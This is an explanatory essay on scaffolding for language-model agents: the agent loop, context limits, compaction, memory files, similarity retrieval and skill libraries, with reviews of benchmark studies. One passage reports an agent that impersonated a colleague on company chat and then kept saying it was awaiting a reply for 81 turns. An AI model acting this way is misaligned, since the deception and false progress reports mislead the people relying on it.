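# Scaffolding for language-model agents: memory, critics and tools, and what they cannot supply

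## What does a language model lack when it has to act over many steps?

A language model is a program that takes text and produces more text. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing, which sets its weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. A chatbot uses such a model to answer one message at a time. In an agent, a surrounding program calls the same kind of model repeatedly, carrying out the action it chooses and returning the result each time. The model can then repair software, operate a website or play a computer game over hundreds or thousands of steps. Scaffolding is everything that people add around the model for this purpose without changing its weights. A harness is a specific program built from scaffolding, such as Claude Code, which programmers use to write and edit software.

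Usage of "scaffolding" and "harness" varies. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions, output format) and "harness" for the code that runs the loop, but notes that product makers often call everything except the model a harness. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats the words as synonyms. There is less dispute about what a harness contains. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) requires four elements: a loop, a tool interface, a way to manage what enters the model's input, and controls such as limits and checks.

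### The agent loop

A language model is stateless, meaning it keeps nothing between calls. If an agent opens a file at step 3, the model has no trace of that file at step 4 unless the surrounding program, called the harness, sends the contents again. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that the harness must therefore send the new material at every turn along with all past actions, tool descriptions and instructions.

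We write I for the fixed instructions (the task, any standing rules, the list of available actions), mₜ for the agent's notes at step t, and hₜ for the recent history of actions and results. One step then runs as follows.

1. The harness builds the input, xₜ = (I, mₜ, hₜ).
2. The model M maps that input to an action, aₜ = M(xₜ).
3. The harness carries out the action in the environment and collects the result, oₜ.
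4. The harness adds the pair (aₜ, oₜ) to the history, and drops or condenses older entries if the history has grown too long. This gives hₜ₊₁.
5. The agent updates its notes in the light of the result, which gives mₜ₊₁. In many harnesses, writing a note is itself an action that the model chooses.
6. The loop starts again, unless the model has delivered a final answer or the run has reached a limit.

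Suppose a model has to repair a program whose login test fails. It might first run the test and get an error message pointing to line 40 of a file. Opening that file next makes sense only because the harness put the error message into the model's second input. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) documents a working harness with almost the same cycle. After each tool result, that harness checks whether the accumulated text has passed a threshold and, if so, replaces older history with a summary, a step called compaction.

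The early form of this loop is ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". In *ReAct* (2022), Yao, Zhao and colleagues had the model choose each action from the full record of observations and actions so far, cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ). They added the "thought", a piece of text that doesn't change the environment but stays in the record for later steps. The model was meant to use thoughts to break down the goal, track progress and adjust the plan. With Google's PaLM-540B model and one or two worked examples in the prompt, ReAct beat systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and by 10 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Yao and colleagues also reported a failure that recurs in later agents, in which the model gets stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions.

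*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed ReAct's performance to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test problems, rather than to the interleaved thoughts. The cycle itself remained in use, and *Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes later forms in which the model writes code that can combine several tool calls in one action or start sub-agents, which are further model instances with their own inputs.

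### How much of a long run fits

The context window is the limited amount of text and images a model can read at one step. It is measured in tokens, chunks of text that are often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages and lists windows of 1 million tokens for the company's newest models.

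An agent can fill these context windows quickly. If each step adds 1,500 tokens of action and result, a window of 200,000 tokens is full after about 133 steps, and sooner in practice because the instructions take up room too. A window of 1 million tokens lasts for about 667 steps. Long runs go well past both. Anthropic compares two of its models at step 14,000 of a Pokémon game, which at 1,500 tokens a step would come to 21 million tokens. At that point the smaller window would hold less than 1% of the history and the larger one about 5%. Li and colleagues report a similar scale for StuLife, a benchmark that simulates a student's semester, where an agent typically needs 3,000 to 5,000 model calls.

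A harness can store the complete record on disk, but the model reads only what the harness puts back into the window. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that it is difficult to know which tokens later turns will need. A larger window does not fully solve the problem, because accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, which Anthropic's *Context windows* calls context rot.

### How small errors add up

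An agent also has more chances to fail on a longer task. Suppose it takes every step correctly with the same probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of completing t steps is then pᵗ. If it is right 99% of the time, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the task length H at which the success rate falls to s, which is H = ln(s) / ln(p). At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of success falls to one half after 69 steps, and at 99.9% it does so after 693. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would barely show on a test of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times as long.

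The calculation assumes constant accuracy and no recovery, and real agents break both assumptions. Sinha and colleagues tested whether p stays constant, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then named one word per turn, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B, the best of the small open models they tried in this set-up, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the history, accuracy on later turns dropped further, because errors in the input made the models more likely to err. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not show this effect, so it seems to be a weakness of particular models rather than of the loop itself.

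An agent can still complete a task after making an error if it repairs the error in time. For example, an agent that breaks a program can run the tests, read the failure and fix its edit, losing only a few steps. If an agent with accuracy p at each step repairs a fraction r of its errors before they do lasting damage, the chance of a fatal error at each step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). Repairing nine errors in ten therefore has the same effect as making a tenth as many, and an agent with 99% accuracy at each step then completes 100 steps about 90% of the time.

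Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors by agents working on websites and in desktop applications. The agents recovered from 725 of them (52%) without help, often within a few steps. If r is 52%, the success rate given by the formula over 100 steps rises from 37% to about 62%. This is only an illustration, since it ignores the extra steps that recovery takes, and the recovery rate varies a great deal. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, recovered from about 19% of its erroneous steps.

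Recovery rates are lower under stricter standards. *SecondChance* (2026) counts correcting an error separately from recovering completely. Its best-performing model, GPT-6.1 Sol, recovered completely in 16% of cases unaided and in 27% when given a repair plan. The 129 test cases include 57 errors with no known fix, which limits the possible score. Even so, finishing the task is weak evidence that the model fixed the original error. In one test environment, 40 of the 84 runs that finished the task after an error left that error in place.

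Agents' success rates on tasks of different lengths offer an indirect check on the simple formula. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), argued that a constant failure rate fitted the results of METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. He took this as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. In February 2026 he withdrew the claim of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which every model's failure rate declined as the task went on.

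Hamilton's curve has a parameter k, which equals 1 when the failure rate is constant and is below 1 when the rate declines. It was about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans. For a task ten times as long as one completed half the time, a constant rate implies success about 0.1% of the time, the agents' curve about 6%, and the human curve about 20%. Better recovery would produce such a pattern, but so would a mixture of easy and hard tasks, so we can't tell from the curve alone how well agents repair their mistakes.

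### Planning, goal tracking and mere remembering

Builders add memory, critics and tools to make up for these limits. Memory keeps text outside the context window, usually in files, so that the agent can reread it at a later step. A critic is a separate model call that judges the agent's actions, output or notes and returns comments. Tools are the actions that the harness offers the model, such as running code or clicking a button, and the results they return.

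People also hope that these components will together provide planning and goal tracking. Both terms are easy to use loosely, but an experiment needs precise definitions.

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions by working out what each will lead to, and revising the sequence when a result differs from the one expected. For example, if a game character can jump down from a ledge but cannot climb back up, an agent that plans will check before jumping that it has collected what it needs from the upper level. An experimenter can test for planning by asking the agent for the expected result before each action, setting up situations where the most attractive next move leads to a dead end, or blocking the route halfway to see whether the remaining steps change. Sinha and colleagues distinguish planning, which is deciding on the steps, from execution, which is carrying them out. An experimenter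 can separate the two by giving the agent a correct plan. If the agent now succeeds where it failed before, planning was the missing part, but if it still fails, as the models did with the running total, at least some of the trouble lies in execution.

Goal tracking means keeping an accurate account of the objective, the state of its parts and the evidence for that state, and acting on that account. It requires a goal whose completion somebody can check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as an outcome that must hold at the end, conditions that must hold along the way, a set of permitted actions and a budget. The check has to be made against the actual state of the environment, not the agent's account of it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (Anthropic) gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the test is whether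 the reservation exists in the database. One can therefore test goal tracking by stopping a run at an arbitrary step, asking the agent which parts of the task are finished and on what evidence, comparing its answer with the environment, and seeing whether its next action fits.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a test of this kind in a simulated investment fund. They gave the agent a goal, such as reducing the emissions of the companies in its portfolio, but told it to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. The agent had to look up the fund's size, recognise that the temporary goal was complete, and return to the original one. The researchers scored both what it bought and what it failed to sell, so an agent that correctly restated its goal but kept the polluting companies still scored badly. They tested models from 2024. *Inherited Goal Drift*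 (2026) found that newer agents kept to their goals much more reliably in the same kind of simulation, but often drifted when their history came from a weaker agent that had already drifted.

Both abilities require memory, but memory alone is not enough for either. An agent can have an accurate map in its notes and still not work out a route, and its notes can preserve the goal word for word next to a list that marks unfinished work as done. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents worked together. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. These percentages are rough, because a language model annotated the records and rated its confidence as high for only 38 of them.

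In one released run, for example, an agent had to get the location of a code repository from a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat, then copy the repository and start a server. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. It kept track of the fact that it needed an answer from Alex, but it never checked whether it had asked him.

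## How do memory files and knowledge bases work?

The mechanisms that give an agent memory differ in what triggers the saving, what they write down and what they load back.

To compare memory files and knowledge bases, suppose an agent is playing a text adventure. At step 40 it tries the cellar door of a mill, finds it locked and learns that a brass key opens it. At step 310 it finds the key, unlocks the door and leaves. At step 500 it needs a lamp from the cellar, so it has to know where the cellar is and that the door is unlocked. If it has lost both facts, it must search the village again. If it remembers only that the door was locked, it may waste time looking for a key.

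The 500 steps take 1,500 tokens each, or 750,000 in total. A context window of 1 million tokens would hold them all, so we assume a smaller one of 200,000.

### Compaction

Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a form of compaction that runs on the company's servers. When the input passes a threshold, 150,000 tokens by default, the model summarizes the conversation so far. On later requests, the server drops everything before the summary. The default instruction is to record anything that would help the model continue, including the state of the task, the next steps and what it has learned. Developers can replace this instruction with their own if the summaries leave out details they need.

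Anthropic's *Compaction overview* now recommends a version in which the application chooses when to compact and can keep the last few turns word for word. Anthropic suggests, for example, that a customer-service agent could compact after every few tickets. A simpler rule deletes old tool results without summarising them. In a sample configuration in Anthropic's *Context editing*, deletion starts at 30,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent tool uses.

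With the default threshold, our agent's first compaction comes at about step 100. The fact that the door is locked survives only if the model includes it in the summary. The second summary, at about step 200, is based on the first because the original text is gone. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping the fact, it has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of surviving the four compactions before step 500. The actual chance depends on how important the door seems when the model writes each summary, and it seems unimportant when it has nothing to do with the current errand.

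Summarizing can also change the fact. "The cellar door needs the brass key" may become "the cellar is inaccessible", which leaves out the key the agent needs. A rule that deletes old tool results would remove the observation much sooner, within about 20 steps under the sample configuration, although any remark the agent had made about the door could remain.

### Context resets

A context reset clears the history and starts the model again from a written handover. This may happen when the context window is nearly full or when a working session ends. A reset resembles a compaction that keeps no recent turns, but the handover is usually a set of files, which the agent can correct while it works.

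Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a procedure for software projects that take several sessions. In the first session, the agent creates a progress log, a checklist of features and a reference to any start-up script. It reads these files at the start of each later session and updates the log at the end.

Resets can also compensate for a quirk of a particular model. Anthropic added them to one harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as its context window filled up. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets became unnecessary.

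Suppose our agent writes a handover at step 250 that correctly lists the cellar door as locked. It unlocks the door at step 310, and the program crashes at step 350, before the next handover. In the new session, the agent reads the old file and looks for a key it is already carrying. To limit such losses, Anthropic's memory tool comes with an instruction telling the model to assume that its context window might be reset at any moment and to record progress as it goes.

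### Memory files

Anthropic's memory tool gives the model six commands for memory files: view, create, replace text, insert text, delete and rename. The developer's application carries them out on storage the developer controls. When the tool is available, Anthropic automatically adds an instruction for the model to look through the memory directory before doing anything else.

An agent can update a file by appending or by overwriting. If it appends, it adds the line "Step 310: unlocked the cellar door" beneath "Step 40: cellar door locked, needs brass key". The agent loses nothing, but it has to read both lines and act on the later one. The tool cuts off the view of any file longer than 16,000 characters, so in a long file the agent might read the first line and never retrieve the part containing the second.

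Overwriting keeps the file short and current. To replace a single line, the agent must reproduce the old text exactly, and the command fails if that text occurs more than once. Rewriting the whole file avoids both requirements but deletes any line the agent leaves out. Developers decide whether the create command may overwrite an existing file. Anthropic's reference version returns an error if the file already exists, even though the description given to the model allows overwriting.

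Builders also choose between one file and a directory. A harness can load a single file at the start of every session without relying on the agent to open it, but every line then takes up space in the context window at every step. Anthropic advises keeping CLAUDE.md, the project instructions file that Claude Code loads, under 200 lines and moving reference material into files that load only when needed.

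A directory can hold much more if it has an index. *Deep Dive into Claude Code Harness* (Chou, 2026) describes such an index in Claude Code, based on the source code that Anthropic published by accident on 31 March 2026. Each note has a one-line description. In a separate call, a Claude model receives the user's request and the descriptions of up to 200 notes, then picks at most five to load in full. This is one programmer's reading of the code, and Anthropic may have changed the design since.

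With an index, whether the agent finds a note again depends on its file's description. If the agent recorded the cellar door in a file described as "the miller's prices and opening hours", it would see no reason in the index to open that file at step 500. It would never look up the fact, even though the fact was still on disk.

### Retrieval by similarity

A knowledge base is an organised store of notes or documents from which the harness loads parts when needed. With many thousands of entries, even an index becomes too long to read, so many systems search by embedding similarity. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings tend to have vectors pointing in similar directions. The harness computes a vector for each entry and one for the query, then ranks the entries by the cosine of the angle between the two.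 For a query vector q and an entry vector d,

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖) = Σ qᵢdᵢ / (√(Σ qᵢ²) × √(Σ dᵢ²)).

A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. If q = (3, 4) and d = (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings typically have hundreds or thousands of components.

A high cosine similarity means that two texts are about similar things, not that either is true or up to date. "The cellar door is locked" and "the cellar door is open" will both score well on a query about the cellar door.

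Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, combined similarity with two other signals. They simulated a small town of 25 characters, using the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The harness recorded whatever a character noticed in a "memory stream", a growing list of dated notes in plain English. Before each decision it scored every note:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance.

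Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of game hours since the harness last retrieved the note. The language model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the note is created, with brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the note and the current query. The harness rescales each signal from 0 to 1 across the stored notes, using (x − min) / (max − min). Park and colleagues gave each signal a weight of 1 and put as many of the highest-scoring notes into the prompt as would fit.

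Suppose that our agent uses this score at step 500 with the query "How do I get into the cellar?", that five steps take one game hour, and that the harness has not yet retrieved any of the three notes. The ratings and cosines below are invented. Each cell gives the raw value, then the rescaled one.

| Note | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 40: cellar door locked, needs brass key | 0.63 → 0.00 | 6 → 1.00 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 2.00 |
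| Step 310: unlocked the cellar door | 0.83 → 0.54 | 3 → 0.40 | 0.70 → 0.83 | 1.77 |
| Step 495: ate bread at the inn | 0.995 → 1.00 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 1.00 |

If there is room for only one of the two notes about the door, the agent gets the outdated one and believes that the door is still locked. If both fit, the agent can compare their dates and work out that the door is open.

Retrieving the outdated note also makes the agent more likely to retrieve it again, because recency is measured from the last retrieval. If the agent repeats the query an hour later, the outdated note scores 3.00 and the correct one falls to 1.23.

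Park and colleagues added a second kind of entry, the reflection, because raw observations gave the characters little basis for general conclusions. When the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the harness gave the model the 100 latest notes and asked for the three most salient questions those notes could answer. It then retrieved notes for each question, asked the model for insights that cited particular notes as evidence, and stored those insights in the stream. A reflection can remain in the store after the facts behind it change. For example, "The mill has nothing to offer", inferred while the door was locked, would still be there after step 310.

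Most retrieval-based memories still use the scoring method, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026). *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) uses importance ratings and a weighted score to retrieve notes for the same kind of simulated characters.

### MemGPT: moving text in and out of the window

In *MemGPT*, Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023) borrowed the idea of virtual memory from operating systems, which can make a computer's memory appear larger than it is by moving data between fast memory and disk. MemGPT treated the context window as the fast memory and a database as the disk. This mattered a great deal at the time because the GPT-4 model they used had a window of about 8,000 tokens.

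MemGPT divided the context window into fixed instructions, a small block of notes that the model could edit, and a queue of recent messages. It kept two stores outside the window, a record of every message and an archive for longer documents. When the window reached a set level, such as 70% full, the harness inserted a warning so that the model could save anything important. At 100%, the harness removed enough messages to free about half the window and added their content to a running summary. The full messages stayed in the record, which the model could search by calling a function.

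A poor summary therefore does less damage than it would under plain compaction. The record still contains the exact words about the locked door and the unlocking, but the agent has to think to search for them. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "memory blindness" for cases where an agent doesn't know that the fact it needs is in storage. A search can also end too early. Packer and colleagues found that the model often stopped paging through results before reaching the end. If the note from step 40 is on the first page and the one from step 310 is on the third, an agent that stops after the first page will look for the key again.

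In a test with questions about earlier conversations, MemGPT raised GPT-4's accuracy from 32.1% to 92.5%. Without MemGPT, the model had only a summary of those conversations, whereas MemGPT could search the full text. The result is therefore better evidence for keeping the original text than for MemGPT's way of managing it.

MemGPT later became a commercial platform, Letta. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes newer research systems that extend the comparison with operating systems, including HiAgent, which groups an agent's working memory by subgoal. Current harnesses also warn the model before they remove text. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* explains that Inspect, the framework the institute uses for testing models, starts compaction by default when the context window is 90% full. If the model has a memory tool, Inspect first warns it to save content to memory.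 Anthropic has concentrated on letting the model choose what to keep, through summaries and ordinary files, instead of building a retrieval system around it.

### Libraries of skills

A store can also hold procedures. An early example is *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that played Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. GPT-4 proposed a task, such as crafting a stone shovel, and wrote a short program to carry it out. The harness ran the program and returned any errors along with the state of the game. A separate GPT-4 call judged whether the task was complete. If it was not, GPT-4 revised the program, for up to four rounds.

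The harness added a program to the library only after the second call accepted it. Each entry contained the program and the embedding of a short description. For each new task, the harness retrieved the five closest programs and placed them in the prompt so GPT-4 could call them from new code. A program for making a shovel could reuse one for making sticks.

The researchers tested what the library contributed by removing it. Without the library, the agent's discovery of new items tended to level off later on. It still made wooden, stone and iron tools in all three runs, but never a diamond tool, which the full system made in one run out of three. In a new world with four unfamiliar tasks, the full system succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the version without the library succeeded in 11. The library mainly saved time there. Each task averaged between 18 and 21 rounds of prompting with the library,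 and between 26 and 36 without it. Three runs per condition are too few for a precise estimate, and the single diamond tool could be luck, but the library saved time on all four tasks.

Current products often replace the similarity search with a list that the model reads. Claude's version, which Anthropic calls skills, loads a short description of each skill into the context window at the start, and the model opens the full file if the task requires it.

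In the door example, a library like Voyager's would store nothing at step 40, because it accepts only programs that succeed. After step 310 it might contain a program that walks to the mill and unlocks the cellar. At step 500 this program would lead the agent to the right place, but it might then fail because the door is already unlocked. The library stores how to unlock the door but not whether it is currently unlocked, so the agent needs a separate record of that.

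### Who writes, when to read, and what to delete

Designs differ in which component decides what to store. In *Generative Agents* and MemGPT, the harness records everything, which avoids early mistakes about what will matter but leaves more to search through later. With Anthropic's memory tool, the acting model chooses what to write while working on the task. Other systems use a separate model call. Chou reports that Claude Code runs one after each completed turn to extract lasting notes from the transcript. In *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a memory agent runs alongside the acting agent at fixed intervals. It stores stable facts separately from records of what the acting agent has tried, and keeps an account of progress that the acting agent never sees.

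Designs also differ in when the agent reads a note. Loading it at the start is reliable but takes up room in the context window. Letting the agent search for it saves room but depends on the agent noticing that it needs information. *Who Schedules Agent Memory?* (Zhuang, Liu and Ren, 2026) identifies three problems with searching on request: the agent may never start a search, its query may leave out something important, or the task may stall while it waits for results. One mode of their system attaches a condition to each note and delivers the note when the condition holds. For instance, the harness could deliver the note about the unlocked door whenever the agent is about to look for a key.

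Wu and colleagues use a memory agent that decides when to send the acting agent a short reminder and when to stay silent. They designed it partly to address what they call behavioural state decay, in which facts still in the context window stop influencing the acting agent's actions. A larger memory store would not help in these cases, because the agent already has the facts and needs a reminder at the right moment.

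A design also needs a way to remove stale entries. The score in *Generative Agents* only lowers a note's rank as time passes, and retrieving an outdated note can raise its rank again. The memory agent of Wu and colleagues can delete an entry by its identifier once it recognises that the entry is wrong. Anthropic recommends periodically deleting files that have not been accessed for a long time. This limits the size of the store, but how often a file is read is a poor guide to whether it is correct. A correct note about a rarely visited cellar may go unread for hundreds of steps while the agent keeps consulting a false one.

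On Chou's reading, Claude Code keeps old notes but adds a warning to any that are more than a day old, and a background process merges notes that contradict each other. The process can only do this if both notes are in the store. If the agent never wrote down that it had unlocked the door, it will only correct the note that says the door is locked by going back to the mill and trying it.

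## When do stored notes help an agent, and when do they hurt it?

A stored note is worth having if the agent reads it before the decision it bears on, if it is still true by then, and if it saves more work than it takes to write and reread. Researchers have measured effects ranging from large gains to clear losses. The results differ partly because in some experiments the agent wrote notes during the task, and in others it received instructions that people had written beforehand.

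### Where notes have helped

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60.4% on the web search benchmark BrowseComp-Plus without a memory folder and 67.2% with one. It also tested models on BrowseComp, a related benchmark, using compaction instead of a memory folder. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% regardless of its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 rose to 68% and Opus 4.6 to 84% in the same set-up.

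Anthropic takes the second result as a sign that newer models are better at choosing what to keep. But they may also be better at searching, and the scores do not separate the two effects. Giving Sonnet 4.5 the summaries that Opus 4.6 wrote could help separate them. Anthropic was also measuring its own models, and its article does not report the number of questions, a margin of error or a score without compaction.

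A much broader test, *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), examines skills, which are stored procedures. It pairs each of 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, natural science and software engineering, with skills that people wrote. Eighteen combinations of model and harness attempted each task three times with the skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs, and a program checked every result.

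The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science and 11.6 in software engineering, which fits the idea that written procedures help most with work the model learned least about in training.

These figures probably overstate how much skills would help on an arbitrary task, because the researchers excluded tasks from the benchmark if skills made no measurable difference on them. They also didn't test irrelevant text of the same length as a control, so they can't say how much of the gain came from the procedures themselves.

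### How little ten games settle

Few experiments on agent memory have thousands of runs. *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses Slay the Spire 2, a card game in which the player builds a deck over a long series of partly random fights. Its harness keeps no running history. For each decision, it builds a new input from fixed instructions, the legal moves, relevant game rules, summaries of past games, and skills that load when a trigger condition holds. The researchers could therefore remove one kind of memory without changing the rest of the input.

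Gemini 3.1 Pro played ten games at the lowest difficulty in each of five conditions. Without skills or summaries of past games, it won three games with a basic prompt and four with a fuller one. It won six in each of the three conditions with skills, whether or not it also had summaries.

If skills made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the one between three wins and six about 37% of the time. Pooling the conditions gives 18 wins in 30 games with skills and 7 in 20 without, a gap that chance would match or exceed about 15% of the time. Cheng and colleagues therefore call the difference directional and do not claim significance. The equal scores of six also do not show that the summaries were useless.

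If the true win rates were 30% and 60%, an experimenter would need about 40 games per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. The median game takes 80 minutes, so this comparison would require more than 100 hours of play.

### The cost of writing, rereading and obeying

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *Beyond pass@1* and found no benefit from notes. They gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with three attempts at each. They compared an agent using the plain ReAct loop with one that also had a scratchpad. The model could save notes with a tool call, and the harness inserted all saved notes into the instructions at every later step.

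The researchers scored partial progress. They divided each task into three to six subtasks and gave each subtask i a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. The score is then

S = Σ wᵢcᵢ,

where cᵢ is 1 if the agent completed the subtask correctly and 0 if it did not. In one task, which involves fixing a slow database query, finding the cause counts for 0.25, a working fix for 0.35, keeping the data intact for 0.20 and passing the tests for 0.20. An agent that finds the cause and fixes the query, but damages the data and fails the tests, scores 0.60.

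The scratchpad didn't raise any model's score on the tasks that would take a person more than half an hour. Kimi K2.5's score fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and Mistral Small 3.2's fell from 0.71 to 0.58. The average change across the ten models was about −0.05.

Khanal and colleagues count six models as harmed by the scratchpad and four as unaffected, but they apply these labels inconsistently. They call a drop of 0.03 neutral for DeepSeek V3 but harmful for GLM-4.5 Air and Llama 3.3 70B. Counting all three as neutral would leave four models harmed. The comparison also has no margins of error. Still, nine models declined and none improved, which would be unlikely if the scratchpad had no effect.

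An earlier trial with 19 tasks again shows how unstable results from small samples are. The scratchpad raised Mistral Nemo's score by 0.05 in that trial but lowered it by 0.06 in the full study. It lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score by 0.13 in the trial and by only 0.03 in the full study.

The researchers blame overhead. Saving a note uses one of the agent's limited number of steps. Each note also takes up space in every later input, so a 100-token note saved at step 10 of a 60-step run adds 5,000 tokens of reading by the end. This would explain why notes do more harm on longer tasks, where they accumulate. But the comparison does not distinguish overhead from distraction. An experimenter could separate the two by letting the agent save notes without using a step, or by replacing the notes with irrelevant text of the same length.

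The result also comes from only one scratchpad design, tested in conditions where notes had little to add. The agent kept its conversation history, runs ended after at most 70 steps, and the harness cut off tool results at 4,000 characters, so most notes probably repeated something the agent could still see. In the 500-step text adventure, by contrast, an agent that doesn't write a fact down loses it altogether. Khanal and colleagues suggest testing other designs, such as notes that expire or that apply to only one subtask.

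Notes can also create extra work for an agent because it follows them. Many software projects now contain an AGENTS.md file, which gives coding agents an overview of the project and instructions for working on it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2. It used 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had already written such a file.

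Model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, and raised the cost by 20% and 23%. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4% and the cost by up to 19%. None of these changes in success was statistically significant. The developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones (p = 0.038), but this difference would not be significant after a standard correction for the four comparisons made.

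The agents did follow the instructions in their instruction files. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. With a file present, they ran more tests, searched more files and, in the two cases the researchers could measure, put more effort into reasoning. The project overviews did not help them reach the relevant code sooner. GPT-5.1 mini used steps to find and read the instruction file, sometimes repeatedly, although the harness had already put its contents into the context window.

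An instruction file may still help an agent follow a project's conventions, as in the uv example. The experiment checked only whether the code passed the tests, so it did not measure this benefit. The increase in cost may also not occur in every setting. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites another study in which the files saved Codex agents time and tokens, but notes that that study did not control for how the file's contents reached the agent.

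### Irrelevant notes

An agent can also waste effort on notes that have nothing to do with its current decision. After 14,000 steps of Pokémon, Claude Sonnet 3.5, from 2024, had 31 files, many of them records of what other characters had said. Two were nearly identical notes that Caterpie and Weedle are both caterpillars. Anthropic reports that the newer Opus 4.6 had 10 files at the same point, arranged in directories, including a file of lessons from its own failures. Opus 4.6 had also progressed much further in the game, but it is better at many other things too, so we can't attribute its progress to the tidier notes.

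SkillsBench offers some evidence that a lot of guidance helps agents less than a moderate amount. Scores rose 18.0 points on tasks that came with one skill and 19.0 on those with two or three, but only 10.1 on those with four or more. Skills of standard length added 21.5 points, while the most comprehensive ones added 0.7. These comparisons are between different tasks, and the tasks with the longest documentation may have been harder to help with, so the results suggest but don't prove that short guidance is better.

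*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test. It uses 84 of the SkillsBench tasks and makes the human-written skills harder to use in each of three conditions. In the first, the agent has to load all of them. In the second, it decides whether to open them, and in the third, it must also pick them out from among irrelevant skills taken from a collection of 34,000. Performance drops substantially across the three conditions, even though the helpful text is present in all of them.

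### False and outdated notes

Models do much worse with skills they wrote themselves than with skills written by humans. In another SkillsBench condition, the agent wrote its own skills before attempting the task and then used only those. Compared with having no skills, the pass rate fell by 8.1 points for Claude Code with Opus 4.7, by 11.3 for Codex with GPT-5.5 and by 11.5 for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human-written skills raised the same three agents' pass rates by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

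Li and colleagues found three causes in the records. In some runs, the agent never opened the skills it had written. In others, it wrote skills instead of working on the task. Some skills also contained errors stated with confidence, which the agent followed. The researchers do not say how much of the drop each cause explains, so the whole drop cannot be blamed on false notes.

The experiment is also weak evidence about learning from experience, because the agent wrote its skills before trying anything. They could only contain what was already in the model. Voyager, by contrast, stored a program only after running it and judging that it had worked.

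The size of the loss is also uncertain. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that self-written skills lowered scores by an average of only 1.3 points in an earlier version of SkillsBench. The two figures can't be compared directly because the benchmark's tasks changed between versions, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) documents.

Models also tend to repeat errors they find in their history, as in the running-total and investment-fund experiments. Compaction or a reset might eventually remove those errors from the history, but an agent that copies one into a memory file will read it again after every reset.

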